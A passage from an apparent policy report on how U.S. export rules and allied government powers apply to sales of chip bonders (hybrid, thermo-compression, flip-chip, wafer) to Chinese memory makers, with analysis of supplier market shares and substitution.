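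The exemption should hold even where an Entity List entry requires a licence for all items subject to the EAR, as entries commonly do. A Dutch bonder sold to a Footnote 5 entity is subject to the EAR, so such an entry, read alone, would cancel the exemption. But the Footnote 5 rule refers exporters to section 744.11(a)(2)(v) for both the licence requirements and the exclusions from them, and that specific section should prevail over the general wording of an entry. BIS also explained that the rule does not generally apply to the Supplement 4 countries, because their governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the authority to control the key equipment themselves.

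The exemption may also help sellers that do not qualify for it. Unless the buyer's entry sets another policy, BIS reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made machine that performs the same function needs no licence. A Singapore-based applicant could point to an equivalent Dutch or Korean bonder and argue that if BIS refused the licence, a competitor would simply make the sale.

The summaries of BIS's later amendments mention no change to these requirements, but an exporter should read the current paragraph and both country lists before shipping.

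### U.S. machines, parts and people

None of these country exemptions applies to a U.S.-made bonder. Under section 744.16, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence when a listed party takes part in a transaction involving any item its entry covers. If the entry covers everything subject to the EAR, even a U.S.-made EAR99 flip-chip bonder needs a licence.

A Dutch maker might install a bonder at a listed plant without a U.S. licence but then need one to send a U.S.-made replacement motor. Software keys can also need a licence, because BIS classifies a key that unlocks a machine or renews its use the same way as the machine or its corresponding software. If BIS lists a buyer after delivery, any new licence requirement for the machine also applies to later keys.

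A foreign-made machine can also become subject to the EAR because of the value of its U.S. parts. Under the de minimis rule, this happens for most goods going to China when controlled U.S. content exceeds 25% of the machine's value. According to the regulatory text that CustomsMobile reproduces, the seller counts only the parts that would need a licence for the destination under the Commerce Country Chart or the special controls in Part 746, and ignores the end-use and end-user controls in Part 744.

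Suppose a $2 million bonder contains $600,000 of American parts, or 30% of its value. If only $100,000 worth of those parts would need a licence for China, the controlled content is 5% and the machine is below the limit. Parts controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons do not count for China, which excludes many ordinary motors, cameras and computers.

For Footnote 5 buyers, BIS removed the 25% allowance for most listed chipmaking tools that contain certain classes of U.S.-origin chip. A 3B991 bonder with one such chip is subject to the EAR whatever the chip's value. But BIS applied the same licence requirements to machines covered this way, so a Dutch or Korean company shipping from home still needs no licence.

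U.S. citizens and companies face separate limits under section 744.6, even when the equipment is not subject to the EAR. Under one paragraph, they need a licence to support shipments of the most strictly controlled tools to anyone in China, but it does not cover 3B991. Other paragraphs restrict support for advanced chip production and could apply to an American who helps to install a bonder. They generally exempt individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or its close partners, so they are much less likely to restrict an American engineer employed by a Dutch bonder maker than one employed by a Chinese packaging company.

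### When stacking memory counts as making advanced chips

Section 744.23 is an end-use control. It applies when the exporter knows that an item subject to the EAR will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese facility that makes "advanced-node" integrated circuits. If the exporter does not know whether the facility makes them, the exporter still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment on the control list, including 3B991.

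This control does not cover bonder sales to Footnote 5 entities. BIS excluded those entities because it reasoned that the Entity List already required a licence for the same items. The Entity List does require one for an American bonder, but a Dutch bonder shipped from the Netherlands needs no licence under either control.

The end-use control therefore matters mainly when unlisted memory makers buy American bonders, or foreign bonders with enough U.S. content. It is harder to tell whether the control applies to a plant that only packages chips than to one that also fabricates them, and the answer depends partly on how BIS defines advanced DRAM.

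The old definition covered DRAM with a half-pitch, roughly half the distance between repeating features, of 18 nanometres or less. Because stacking could get around that limit, BIS replaced it in December 2024 with two other tests, either of which made a product advanced:

- a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres;
- a memory density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, measured across the whole stack or package.

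The second test makes stacking legally important because a plant can push memory over the density threshold for advanced memory by bonding chips together. For example, a memory chip that holds 16 gigabits and covers 100 square millimetres has a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, which is below the threshold. A stack of two has a density of 0.32, which is above it, and a stack of 12 reaches 1.92.

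The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) then amended and clarified the December rule. The definition of an advanced chip now appears broader, covering cells smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, densities above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or chips with more than 3,000 TSVs. An exporter should confirm these figures in Part 772. If the TSV test applies, a chip made for HBM can count as advanced before anyone stacks it.

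It is unclear whether a plant that only stacks memory "produces" advanced chips. The general EAR definition of production includes assembly and testing, and BIS said it wanted to prevent workarounds, especially for HBM. Both points suggest that stacking counts as production. But BIS has previously treated packaging as separate from fabrication when the packaging does not alter a chip's technology level, and it said the new DRAM definition was not meant to change the current impact of its controls.

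The conditions of the HBM licence exception help to distinguish building HBM stacks from packaging finished stacks beside a processor. The exception lets some memory go to Chinese plants that do the latter, but not to a facility that produces advanced-node chips. That condition would make little sense if placing finished HBM beside a processor always counted as producing advanced-node chips. Building the stack is different because it can raise the memory above the density limit. An exporter should assume that section 744.23 covers a plant that stacks HBM, but has a reasonable argument that it does not cover a plant that uses finished stacks.

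A plant that shares a site with a fab faces another risk. BIS treats physically connected buildings as one facility if advanced production takes place in either, unless the exporter can resolve this red flag, for example with an advisory opinion from BIS.

Section 744.23 also restricts supplies to equipment makers in China. It requires a licence for listed items, subject to the EAR, that will help to develop or produce most kinds of chipmaking equipment there, including tools in 3B991. Part of this control used to cover only "front-end" equipment, the tools that fabricate chips, but BIS removed that limit in December 2024, so packaging equipment is now clearly included. A U.S.-made motion controller on the control list therefore needs a licence if a Chinese company will build it into a 3B991 bonder.

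The exclusion for Footnote 5 entities does not cover this part of the section. If a Dutch company sold a bonder to a Footnote 5 equipment maker that planned to study it and develop a copy, the sale would appear to need a U.S. licence, even though it could sell the same machine to a Footnote 5 memory maker without one.

A temporary general licence gives some relief to foreign bonder makers that buy parts in China. It covers certain less sensitive items sent to Chinese suppliers that work at the direction of a company based in the United States or a partner country. The December 2024 rule set the licence to expire on 31 December 2026.

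### Four sales to a Footnote 5 memory maker

These examples assume that the buyer is a Chinese memory maker with a Footnote 5 designation, that the machine is foreign-made and contains ordinary chips, and that its controlled U.S. content is below 25%.

A Dutch company sells a hybrid bonder and ships it from the Netherlands. The machine is probably in 3B991, which would make it subject to the EAR, but the sale needs no U.S. licence because the Netherlands is in both A:5 and Supplement 4. If the machine is EAR99 instead, it is not subject to the EAR and still needs no licence, so doubts about how to classify hybrid bonders don't affect this sale.

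A Korean company ships a TC bonder from South Korea. The machine is clearly in 3B991 and the United States claims jurisdiction over it, but South Korea is in A:5, so again no U.S. licence is needed. Supplement 4 does not include South Korea, so if the same company sold a Korean-made TSV etcher that met the limits in 3B001.c.4, the equipment rule would require a licence unless South Korea had an equivalent control.

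Now suppose the Korean company first delivers the TC bonder to its subsidiary in China as a demonstration machine, and the memory maker later buys it. The subsidiary needs a licence because the sale takes place inside China and the seller's ultimate parent is Korean. It would not need one if the memory maker had been the intended user when the bonder left South Korea and the bonder had only been stored in a Chinese warehouse before delivery. BIS defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user, so moving a machine from a warehouse to its intended plant does not count.

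Whether the same bonder needs a licence can therefore depend on the timing of the contract. Reselling an exempt Dutch machine can also require a licence. If an unlisted Chinese packaging company bought the hybrid bonder and later sold it to the memory maker, the packaging company would need a licence because its parent is Chinese.

In the fourth sale, a company based in Singapore ships a TC bonder from Singapore. Neither country list includes Singapore, so the company needs a licence. It would not need one under the Footnote 5 requirements if it shipped the machine from a plant in the Netherlands or South Korea. A company with factories in several countries could therefore change whether it needs a licence by choosing which factory ships the order, subject to the laws of that factory's country.

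BIS created a licence exception for listed plants that make only older chips, and equipment in 3B991 is eligible. But only one company qualified when the exception began. The exporter must also notify BIS 45 days before shipment and confirm each year that the equipment is not making advanced chips. A bonder for an HBM line would not meet those conditions.

### CXMT, XMC and unlisted subsidiaries

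The same Singapore sale has a different result if the buyer is CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's leading DRAM maker. Malay Mail (2026) reported in June that the Commerce Department had considered placing CXMT on the Entity List more than a year earlier, and said no updates to the list had been published since 2025. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that no companies were added between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. Between 2018 and 2024, BIS had added names every 35 days on average.

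CXMT appears to be still off the Entity List in early December 2026. The direct evidence is from June, but no report of a listing has followed, and *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that Senator Tom Cotton was calling in November for a ban on CXMT in the U.S. market. A seller should search the list again on the day of shipment.

CXMT is on a different U.S. list, the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies. Being on that list does not by itself mean that a sale needs an export licence. The Pentagon added CXMT in January 2025 and kept it there after a review in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). The company is suing to be removed.

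If no Footnote 5 entity is involved in the transaction, the Singapore-made bonder is not subject to the EAR, so the section 744.23 end-use control cannot apply to it. The seller needs no U.S. licence, even if it knows that CXMT will use the machine to stack HBM. An American TC bonder for the same line would need a licence if CXMT's plant makes advanced DRAM, or if the exporter cannot tell whether it does. If BIS listed CXMT, the Singapore sale would come under U.S. control only if the entry carried Footnote 5. A listing without Footnote 5 would affect American machines and parts but not most foreign-made bonders.

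That distinction also matters for XMC (Wuhan Xinxin Semiconductor Manufacturing). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added 140 entities alongside the equipment rule and gave Footnote 5 to some of them and to some companies already on the list. A seller should look up XMC under its full legal name and check the licence requirement column for Footnote 5. If it is there, the results of the four sales apply to XMC. If not, the Footnote 5 rule does not cover a foreign-made bonder.

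Exporters need to check a buyer's subsidiaries separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extended listing to companies at least 50% owned by listed entities, but BIS suspended that rule in November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, an unlisted subsidiary of a Footnote 5 memory maker is not automatically a Footnote 5 entity, even if its parent owns all of it.

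The seller must still find out who will actually use the machine. BIS's red flags include a new customer that shares senior managers or lead engineers with a listed company, an order for equipment originally customised for a listed company, and a distributor with no factory buying a tool that the supplier would normally install. Each could easily arise with bonders, which makers often adapt to a particular customer's chips. If the suspension ends on schedule, a bonder that an unlisted subsidiary orders in December 2026 could need a licence by the time it ships in February.

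## Who makes bonders, and where

Bonder makers can usually ship directly from the main supplier countries to a Chinese buyer without a U.S. licence, even if the buyer is a Footnote 5 entity. The power to stop these sales therefore lies mainly with the governments of the countries where the makers are headquartered or where they design or build their machines. The more makers elsewhere that could supply the same type of machine, the less one of these governments can achieve alone.

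Sales of all assembly equipment, including bonders, came to about $5.1 billion in 2025, only 4% of the market for chipmaking equipment, according to an estimate by the research firm TechInsights cited in Besi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Yole Group's *Semiconductor Back End Equipment Market Monitor* (2026) ranks Japan's DISCO first among makers of packaging equipment, followed by a group of ASMPT, Besi, Kulicke & Soffa and Hanmi. All four companies in that group make bonders, and Chip Scale Review's *International Directory of Bonding Equipment for 2.5D and 3D Assembly* (2023) lists their addresses in Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea, respectively.

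### Hybrid bonders: one leader, many challengers

Besi dominates chip-to-wafer hybrid bonding. By the end of 2025 it had received orders for more than 150 machines from 18 customers, and CFi.CN's *AI需求爆发 Besi二季度订单翻倍增长* (2026) reported 21 customers in July 2026. According to Besi's annual report, its hybrid bonders and its newest TC bonder, the TC Next, sell for €2 million to €3.5 million and take six to nine months to deliver.

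Besi's position is strongest at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the processors for all the major AI platforms. *Besi's blue ocean is slowly turning redder* (Raaijmakers, 2026) describes Besi as the only supplier of hybrid bonders that TSMC has qualified for high-volume production. To qualify a machine, a chipmaker tests it on its own products and approves it for the production line. A rival bonder with equally good published specifications cannot replace Besi's until it has passed those tests.

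Raaijmakers also reports that ASMPT, SUSS of Germany and Shibaura of Japan are already shipping hybrid bonders, though shipped machines may be only trial units. In November 2026, a Chinese broker's note, *电子行业ASMPT 26Q3跟踪报告* (鄢, 谌 and colleagues, 2026), described ASMPT's hybrid bonder as still going through sampling, evaluation and qualification with processor and memory makers. There is little evidence yet that Besi's rivals can support a high-volume production line.

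Besi's chief executive, Richard Blickman, told analysts in 2026 that twenty hybrid bonders were in development worldwide. The count is credible because Blickman had no reason to exaggerate the competition, but some of these projects will surely fail, and Raaijmakers expects a wave of mergers. The column contrasts hybrid bonding with extreme ultraviolet lithography, where the Dutch company ASML has no competitor because the technology was too difficult for Canon and Nikon. Hybrid bonding is also difficult, but a well-funded equipment maker can master it.

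Four of the challengers are in South Korea. *Korea's hybrid-bonding push targets Besi* (Raaijmakers, 2026) describes four projects, each with different industrial backers, and a growing determination in Korea to rely less on the Dutch supplier. Hanwha Semitech developed its first hybrid bonder with SK hynix in 2021, according to TrendForce, and SK hynix is now evaluating one on a production line. Hanmi is developing its own, and LG Electronics plans mass production by 2028. The fourth project is probably at SEMES, Samsung's equipment subsidiary. In Japan, Canon was aiming in 2025 for a 2026 launch, according to *Hybrid bonding heats up as Canon and LG take on established players* (Raaijmakers, 2025), and Tokyo Electron has also shown interest.

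Besi started work on hybrid bonding in 2017 and brought its first machine to market in 2021. Hanwha started developing TC bonders in 2020 and won its first order from SK hynix in March 2025. If four or five years is typical for newcomers, several of the current projects could produce saleable machines before 2030.

In its annual report, Besi expects HBM5 production to begin in 2028 or 2029, and HBM5 is the earliest generation for which SK hynix expects hybrid bonding to be ready. Besi's lead may therefore shrink just as HBM makers start to need hybrid bonders in large numbers. A control that relied on the Netherlands alone would have its greatest effect in the next few years, mostly on processors built from stacked chips.

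### TC bonders: South Korea leads in memory

For TC bonders that stack HBM, the leading country is South Korea. Asiae's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025) gives TechInsights' estimates of each maker's share of revenue in the first nine months of 2025:

| Maker | Country | Share of HBM TC bonder revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Hanmi | South Korea | 71.2% |
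| SEMES | South Korea | 13.1% |
| ASMPT | Singapore | 5.6% |
| Yamaha Robotics | Japan | 5.6% |
| All others | various | 4.5% |

Hanmi and SEMES together had 84.3% of the HBM TC bonder market. Hanmi's revenue of $247.7 million implies that this market was about $348 million for the nine months. Saroha estimated the market for all TC bonders at $850 million in 2025, so a large part of it, probably close to half, is for uses other than HBM.

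The shares may be unreliable because Hanmi itself publicised them and they seem to understate Hanwha's revenue. Hanwha had won orders worth 80.5 billion won by May 2025, according to *한미반도체 VS 한화세미텍, TC본더 특허분쟁 조정 돌입…재판 연기* (권, 2026). That is about $54 million, more than three times the roughly $16 million that the estimates imply for all the unnamed makers combined. Hanwha may have booked some of the revenue after September, but the true Korean share could also be higher than the table shows.

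Hanwha's entry ended Hanmi's near-monopoly at SK hynix. TC bonders had returned Hanwha Semitech to profit by the second quarter of 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Hanwha Semitech expands packaging tools as TCB turns profitable*). Hanmi and Hanwha have been suing each other over patents since Hanmi filed the first case in December 2024, and they agreed to mediation in late 2026. If mediation fails and a court bans one of the machines, SK hynix could lose a supplier without any government action.

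ASMPT has a small share of the memory market but is much stronger in TC bonders for processors. In July 2026 it announced that packaging subcontractors had ordered more than 50 machines for attaching large assemblies of chips to a package substrate, according to Evertiq's *ASMPT secures orders for more than 50 chip-to-substrate bonding tools* (2026). The company's third-quarter results, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月之二零二六年第三季度未经审核业绩公布* (2026), also report a repeat order from a large chipmaker for machines that bond chips to wafers. Memory makers, however, were postponing some of their larger investments.

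Besi and Kulicke & Soffa also sell TC bonders. Besi received $20 million for five TC Next machines, or $4 million each, according to *Besi's balancing act to secure its leading position in hybrid bonding* (Raaijmakers, 2025). Six customers had ordered the model by early 2026. Besi intends the machine for HBM4 and HBM5 as well as processors, so it could compete directly with the Korean machines.

Hanmi is moving the other way, from memory into processor packaging. In September 2026, *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보* (이, 2026) reported that a Taiwanese chip manufacturer had put Hanmi bonders into a production line for AI processors, the first Korean machines of their kind to pass its qualification. *Hanmi Semiconductor reportedly lands first back-end foothold at Terafab* (Li, 2026) describes a packaging-equipment order from Elon Musk's planned chip complex in the United States. In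 October, Hanmi showed five packaging machines for large AI processors, according to *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch, expands 2.5D AI chip packaging* (Chiang, 2026). As makers enter each other's markets, buyers have more possible sources for a replacement.

### Flip-chip and wafer bonders

Flip-chip bonders have the most suppliers. Chip Scale Review's directory lists at least ten independent companies that make them, including ASMPT, Besi, Hanmi, Kulicke & Soffa, Panasonic of Japan, Finetech of Germany and Palomar of the United States. Hanmi added another model in 2026, the FC Bonder 3.5, which it designed for AI packages (Wang's *Hanmi targets advanced packaging market with FC Bonder 3.5* (2026)).

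The market for bonders can be more concentrated than a long list of makers suggests. Finetech, for example, sells manual and semi-automated machines as well as automatic ones, and a factory that places thousands of chips an hour can't use a hand-operated bonder. According to TechInsights figures in Besi's annual report, Besi held between 78% and 82% of the market for placing chips with accuracy finer than 7 micrometres in each year from 2020 to 2024. That category excludes TC bonders but should include precise flip-chip machines.

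Besi's revenue suggests a share smaller than 80%. The company estimates that 60% of its 2025 revenue, or about €355 million (around $400 million), came from applications that need this accuracy. That is less than half of the $895 million that TechInsights estimates for the whole category that year, though the two sources may define the category differently. Besi is clearly a major supplier of precise flip-chip bonders, but the 80% figure is too uncertain to measure Dutch control over them.

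A different group of companies makes wafer bonders. EV Group, in St. Florian am Inn, Austria, makes permanent and temporary wafer bonders as well as chip-to-wafer machines. Its competitors include SUSS in Germany and Tokyo Electron and Ayumi in Japan. The directory also lists a British maker, Applied Microengineering. A control on temporary bonders would therefore depend more on Austria, Germany and Japan than on the Netherlands or South Korea.

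### Headquarters, design office and factory

An official may not be able to tell from a maker's headquarters which government can block exports of its machines. In a 2022 brief, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that all ten of the largest chip-equipment makers had factories abroad. The three largest American makers had told investors that they could, if needed, supply listed Chinese chipmakers from their foreign factories.

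Reviewers of the CSET brief said that Dutch equipment makers did little of their manufacturing abroad. Besi is an exception. Its activities are divided among several countries:

- **Headquarters:** Duiven, in the Netherlands.
- **Design:** mainly Europe. The bonders most relevant to AI carry the name of Datacon, an Austrian company that Besi bought, and Besi has a development site at Radfeld in Austria. It has also added development staff in Singapore.
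- **Production:** almost entirely Asia, with factories in Malaysia, China and Vietnam. Only highly customised machines come from Europe.

Besi expanded its cleanrooms in Malaysia and Singapore in 2025 to produce hybrid bonders and the TC Next. In its first-quarter 2026 results, Besi said it was adding capacity in Vietnam for ordinary machines, which would free space in Malaysia for the advanced ones.

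A Dutch control that applied only to goods leaving the Netherlands would miss most of these machines. The Dutch government would need legal power over what a Dutch company's foreign subsidiaries sell, or over the designs, software and parts that Besi sends to its factories. Austria may have similar power over designs that leave Radfeld, and Malaysia could block exports of the finished machines.

Besi, a Dutch group, probably exports most of its machines from Malaysia. It is unclear whether the U.S. rule exempts such a group's Malaysian subsidiary, and this uncertainty could affect many of Besi's sales to Footnote 5 entities.

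The American company Applied Materials bought 9% of Besi's shares in 2025 and is raising its holding to about 20%, according to Evertiq's *Applied Materials to increase strategic Investment in Besi* (2026). A stake of that size would not normally make Applied Materials the ultimate parent, so the U.S. rule should continue to treat Besi as Dutch. The two companies also sell joint production lines, and the United States could restrict Applied Materials' part of them. But the lines installed by the end of 2025 contained only 30 of the more than 150 hybrid bonders customers had ordered, so a buyer can evidently use a Besi machine without the rest of the line.

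ASMPT is difficult to assign to one government. It is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, its shares trade in Hong Kong, and much of its management is in Singapore. Supplement 4 lists none of these places, so none of them would qualify ASMPT for that exemption. Its subsidiary ASMPT AMICRA makes flip-chip and high-precision die bonders in Regensburg, Germany, and a machine exported from there would be subject to German controls whatever the parent's nationality.

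Hanmi and EV Group are simpler cases because each designs and builds its machines mainly in its home country. Kulicke & Soffa has its headquarters in Singapore but operates internationally. For a company like that, or for SUSS or ASMPT, a licensing officer should ask where each machine was built and which subsidiary is exporting it.

### Sales to China

China is an important and growing market for bonders, although the evidence shows more clearly that sales are rising than how much they are worth. Besi's named customers include the large Chinese packaging companies JCET, Tongfu, Huatian and Forehope. Besi's orders rose from €259.9 million in the first half of 2025 to €425.1 million in the second, and it listed AI-related demand from Chinese packaging companies first among the causes. It reported that trade restrictions had not reduced its revenue or orders in 2024 or 2025.

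Besi's total orders kept growing in 2026, reaching €342.6 million in the third quarter, almost double the figure a year earlier (Kitson, 2026, *Chip company Besi sees order intake rise sharply thanks to strong demand*). The total covers all regions, so it doesn't show whether Chinese demand grew at the same rate.

There is less evidence on sales of TC bonders to Chinese memory makers. In April 2025, TrendForce (2025) cited a Korean press report that these orders were rising as China expanded production of HBM2, an older generation. Hanmi presented three new bonders for AI packaging at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2026, according to Asiae's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026). The presentation shows that Hanmi wants customers but is not evidence of sales, and the company has reportedly halted shipments to China.

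### Who could replace a missing supplier

A simple test of a government's leverage is to suppose that it stops the largest maker of a machine from selling to China, and then count the independent companies that could take that maker's place. A replacement should already make a good enough machine, be able to deliver it in quantity, and be outside that government's control.

| Machine | Largest or best-known suppliers | Possible replacements abroad | Governments that would need to act |
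|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-to-wafer hybrid bonder | Besi | ASMPT, SUSS and Shibaura, but unproven in high volume | the Netherlands now; later also Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea |
| TC bonder for HBM | Hanmi, SEMES, Hanwha | ASMPT, Yamaha Robotics, Besi | South Korea, Singapore, Japan and the Netherlands |
| TC bonder for processors | ASMPT | Besi, Kulicke & Soffa, Hanmi | Singapore, the Netherlands and South Korea |
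| Flip-chip bonder | Besi, ASMPT | at least eight other companies | the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Germany and others |
| Wafer bonder, permanent or temporary | EV Group | SUSS, Tokyo Electron, Ayumi | Austria, Germany and Japan |

The last column lists each maker's home government. The cooperation of any other country where a maker has a factory would also matter, as Malaysia's would for Besi's machines.

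Hybrid bonders are the only bonders for which a single government could currently stop most of the supply, and the Dutch government could do this only if it can control machines built in Malaysia. A company like TSMC needs a proven machine for very large volumes, but a Chinese chipmaker without access to Besi might accept an unproven bonder from ASMPT or SUSS and tolerate low yields while it learned to use it.

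South Korea's share of the HBM bonder market gives it less leverage than it seems to. To replace the Korean makers worldwide, other makers would have to produce more than six times as many machines as they do now. But under a control on China, they would have to replace only the machines that China buys from South Korea. Other makers have at most 15.7% of the market. If China bought 10% of the world's HBM bonders, all from South Korea, these makers could replace those machines by raising their output by about 64%.

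An order to ASMPT for more than 50 machines suggests an increase of that size is possible. SK hynix's June 2026 order from Hanmi was for about 15. The two orders were for different kinds of TC bonder, and ASMPT would need time to adapt its production, but it already sells machines for HBM. If Korea imposed controls without Singapore's cooperation, they could therefore delay a Chinese memory maker but not stop it.

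Replacements might arrive slowly if the whole industry is short of machines. *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Hanmi has warned that demand for HBM bonders could exceed supply from 2027. Hanmi benefits if customers order early, so its demand forecast may be too high. But if it is right, a Chinese buyer that lost its Korean supplier would have to compete with SK hynix, Samsung and Micron for the remaining machines.

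SEMES is an unlikely replacement because its parent, Samsung, would have little reason to equip a Chinese competitor. Hanwha and Hanmi compete with each other, but South Korea could block exports from both with one decision. Even if all four Korean hybrid bonders succeed, only one more government would have to cooperate. A successful machine from Canon or SUSS would add another, and a Dutch control that worked in 2026 might need Japanese or German support soon after a Chinese chipmaker qualified that machine.

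## What each supplier government can control

The Netherlands, Germany, Austria and Japan can each require a licence for bonders without waiting for an international agreement. South Korea probably needs other governments to act with it. None of the five appears to have listed a bonder so far. All five have weaker powers over named buyers, chipmaking as an end use, and machines their companies build abroad.

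*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, CSIS, 2025) is the fullest public comparison of these powers. It describes the law as of March 2025 and leaves out Austria. Official texts from 2026 fill part of that gap and show that Germany can do more than the comparison suggests.

### The Wassenaar route

Governments traditionally agree on export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods that also have military uses). Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists all five supplier countries as members, as well as the United States and Russia. Singapore and Malaysia are not members, so adding bonders to the Wassenaar lists would not commit either country to require licenses for bonders leaving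 its territory.

To add a bonder to the control list, a member would first propose a technical description of the machine. Specialists from the member governments would negotiate the wording in the Experts Group, which the Netherlands chairs. The plenary, which usually meets in December, could then adopt the entry if no member objected. Each government would still have to write the entry into its own law and decide on licences itself. Allen and Goldston estimate that adding an item can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances.

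Members apply the list voluntarily, so deciding by consensus suits the arrangement, but it gives every member a veto. The founding document also rules out measures against any state or group of states, so an entry could describe a bonder but not single out China.

The Wassenaar list does not appear to include bonders. The U.S. list broadly follows the Wassenaar list, and BIS controls the bonders in 3B991 only for anti-terrorism reasons, which are a matter of U.S. policy.

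Russia's war against Ukraine has made agreement within the Wassenaar Arrangement harder but not impossible. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions to the control list. Members still updated entries on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment that year, and an earlier plenary adopted a new control on technology for making metal powders used in 3D printing. A proposal to control bonders would therefore not fail automatically, but Russia has little reason to approve a control that would mainly affect China.

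The United States might also not push hard for the proposal. CSIS's spring 2026 commentary *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that BIS had restricted travel to Wassenaar and cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments.

A proposal blocked at Wassenaar can still be useful, because it leaves a technical description that many governments have already negotiated. SIPRI found that a growing number of states, and the EU, have adopted controls on items that Wassenaar members had proposed and discussed, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one".

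### What the EU leaves to its members

The main EU law is *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, usually known as the dual-use regulation. Its Annex I lists goods that need a licence to leave the EU from any member state. National authorities decide on licence applications and enforce the rules. As Allen and Goldston point out, a member state could approve every application it received.

Until recently, Annex I followed what Wassenaar and similar groups had formally adopted. In 2025 the European Commission also added items that Wassenaar had discussed but not adopted. It used Article 17(1) of the regulation, which lets it update the list to match commitments that member states have accepted within these groups, even if the group as a whole has not agreed. Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* (2025) discusses the article's wording.

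This route is much faster than a Wassenaar listing. Member states unanimously endorsed the new commitments on 23 May 2025, according to ChemRadar's *Update to the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2025). The Commission adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) on 8 September, and it took effect on 15 November, just under six months after the endorsement. The EU could list a bonder the same way, but a government would first have to propose it within Wassenaar, and every EU member would probably have to support it.

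The newest version of Annex I took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a summary by a German export software company, describes additions to entry 3B501 for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for extreme ultraviolet lithography and for cleaning single wafers. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) gives a similar account. Neither mentions bonders, but both cover only some of the changes, so an exporter should check the entry itself. The addition for cleaning equipment is especially relevant because hybrid bonding lines wash wafers before joining them.

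Member states can also act alone. Article 9 lets a government ban the export of goods not listed in Annex I, or require a licence for it, for reasons of public security or human rights. The government must notify the Commission, which publishes the measure.

Article 10 then lets other member states use the published list. If the Netherlands listed a hybrid bonder, Germany could require a licence for the same kind of machine without creating its own entry. But the licence requirement is not automatic. According to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *European Commission publishes compilation of national export control lists*, the national authority informs the exporter that it must apply for a licence. Article 10 therefore works best when officials already know about a planned sale.

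Lithuania's national export control list may already cover bonders. The list identifies goods by customs heading, and the European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) shows that the list includes heading 8486, which covers machines for making semiconductor devices and assembling chips. However, Lithuania uses the list to ban exports through its road crossings with non-EU countries, not to license sales worldwide. A bonder maker could reasonably dispute whether the ban gives another government grounds to require a license for a shipment to China.

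An EU government can control exports of unlisted goods based on their use, but only for a few uses. Article 4 covers weapons of mass destruction, military use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods. It does not cover making HBM for commercial AI processors. The military-use ground might not apply to China, because the EU's arms embargo on China rests on a political declaration from 1989.

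The EU has no equivalent of the U.S. Entity List. It can impose sanctions on a named company, but only if all member governments agree. Its controls on technical assistance, such as repair and training, apply to the same narrow uses as Article 4. A government has more control over servicing if it adds a machine's spare parts, software and technical data to its export control list, since a repair often needs at least one of them.

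### The Netherlands

The Dutch national list covers lithography, deposition, etching and metrology (measuring) equipment, with related software and technology, according to *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026). That July 2026 summary does not mention bonders or other packaging equipment.

The Netherlands could add a bonder under Article 9. It used that power in 2023 to control chipmaking tools that Wassenaar did not cover, as CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls on Semiconductor Equipment* describes. Dutch and Japanese controls contradict the claim in the spring 2026 CSIS commentary that neither country can control goods outside Wassenaar without legislative work. The commentary is more convincing on the political drawbacks of acting alone.

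The time needed has varied widely:

- **2023:** the government announced its first controls on 8 March, and they took effect in September, almost six months later.
- **2024:** an extension to less advanced lithography machines took effect on 7 September, the day after its announcement.
- **2025:** a further expansion, announced on 15 January, took effect on 1 April, after 11 weeks.

These periods start at the public announcement and exclude earlier preparation, so a bonder control would take longer when counted from the first proposal. Buyers can use the notice period to stock up. With 11 weeks' notice, a Chinese buyer could receive hybrid bonders it had already ordered from Besi, but would struggle to obtain new ones because of the delivery times.

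Dutch controls formally apply to all destinations outside the EU. When deciding on a licence, officials consider the product, its use, the end user and the destination. If the Netherlands added bonders to its control list, officials could therefore refuse a licence for a sale to a memory maker and approve one for a sale to a camera-sensor plant. Without that listing, they can stop a sale only on the narrow grounds in Article 4. The Netherlands has not used the option to extend those grounds to cases where the exporter merely suspects a prohibited use.

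Dutch controls on servicing also depend on which goods are listed. Allen and Goldston mention a report that the government declined to renew ASML's licence to service its machines in China and supply spare parts for them. The government could restrict servicing of bonders in a similar way if it listed the necessary parts, software and technology. For unlisted goods, Dutch law prohibits technical assistance only in connection with weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them.

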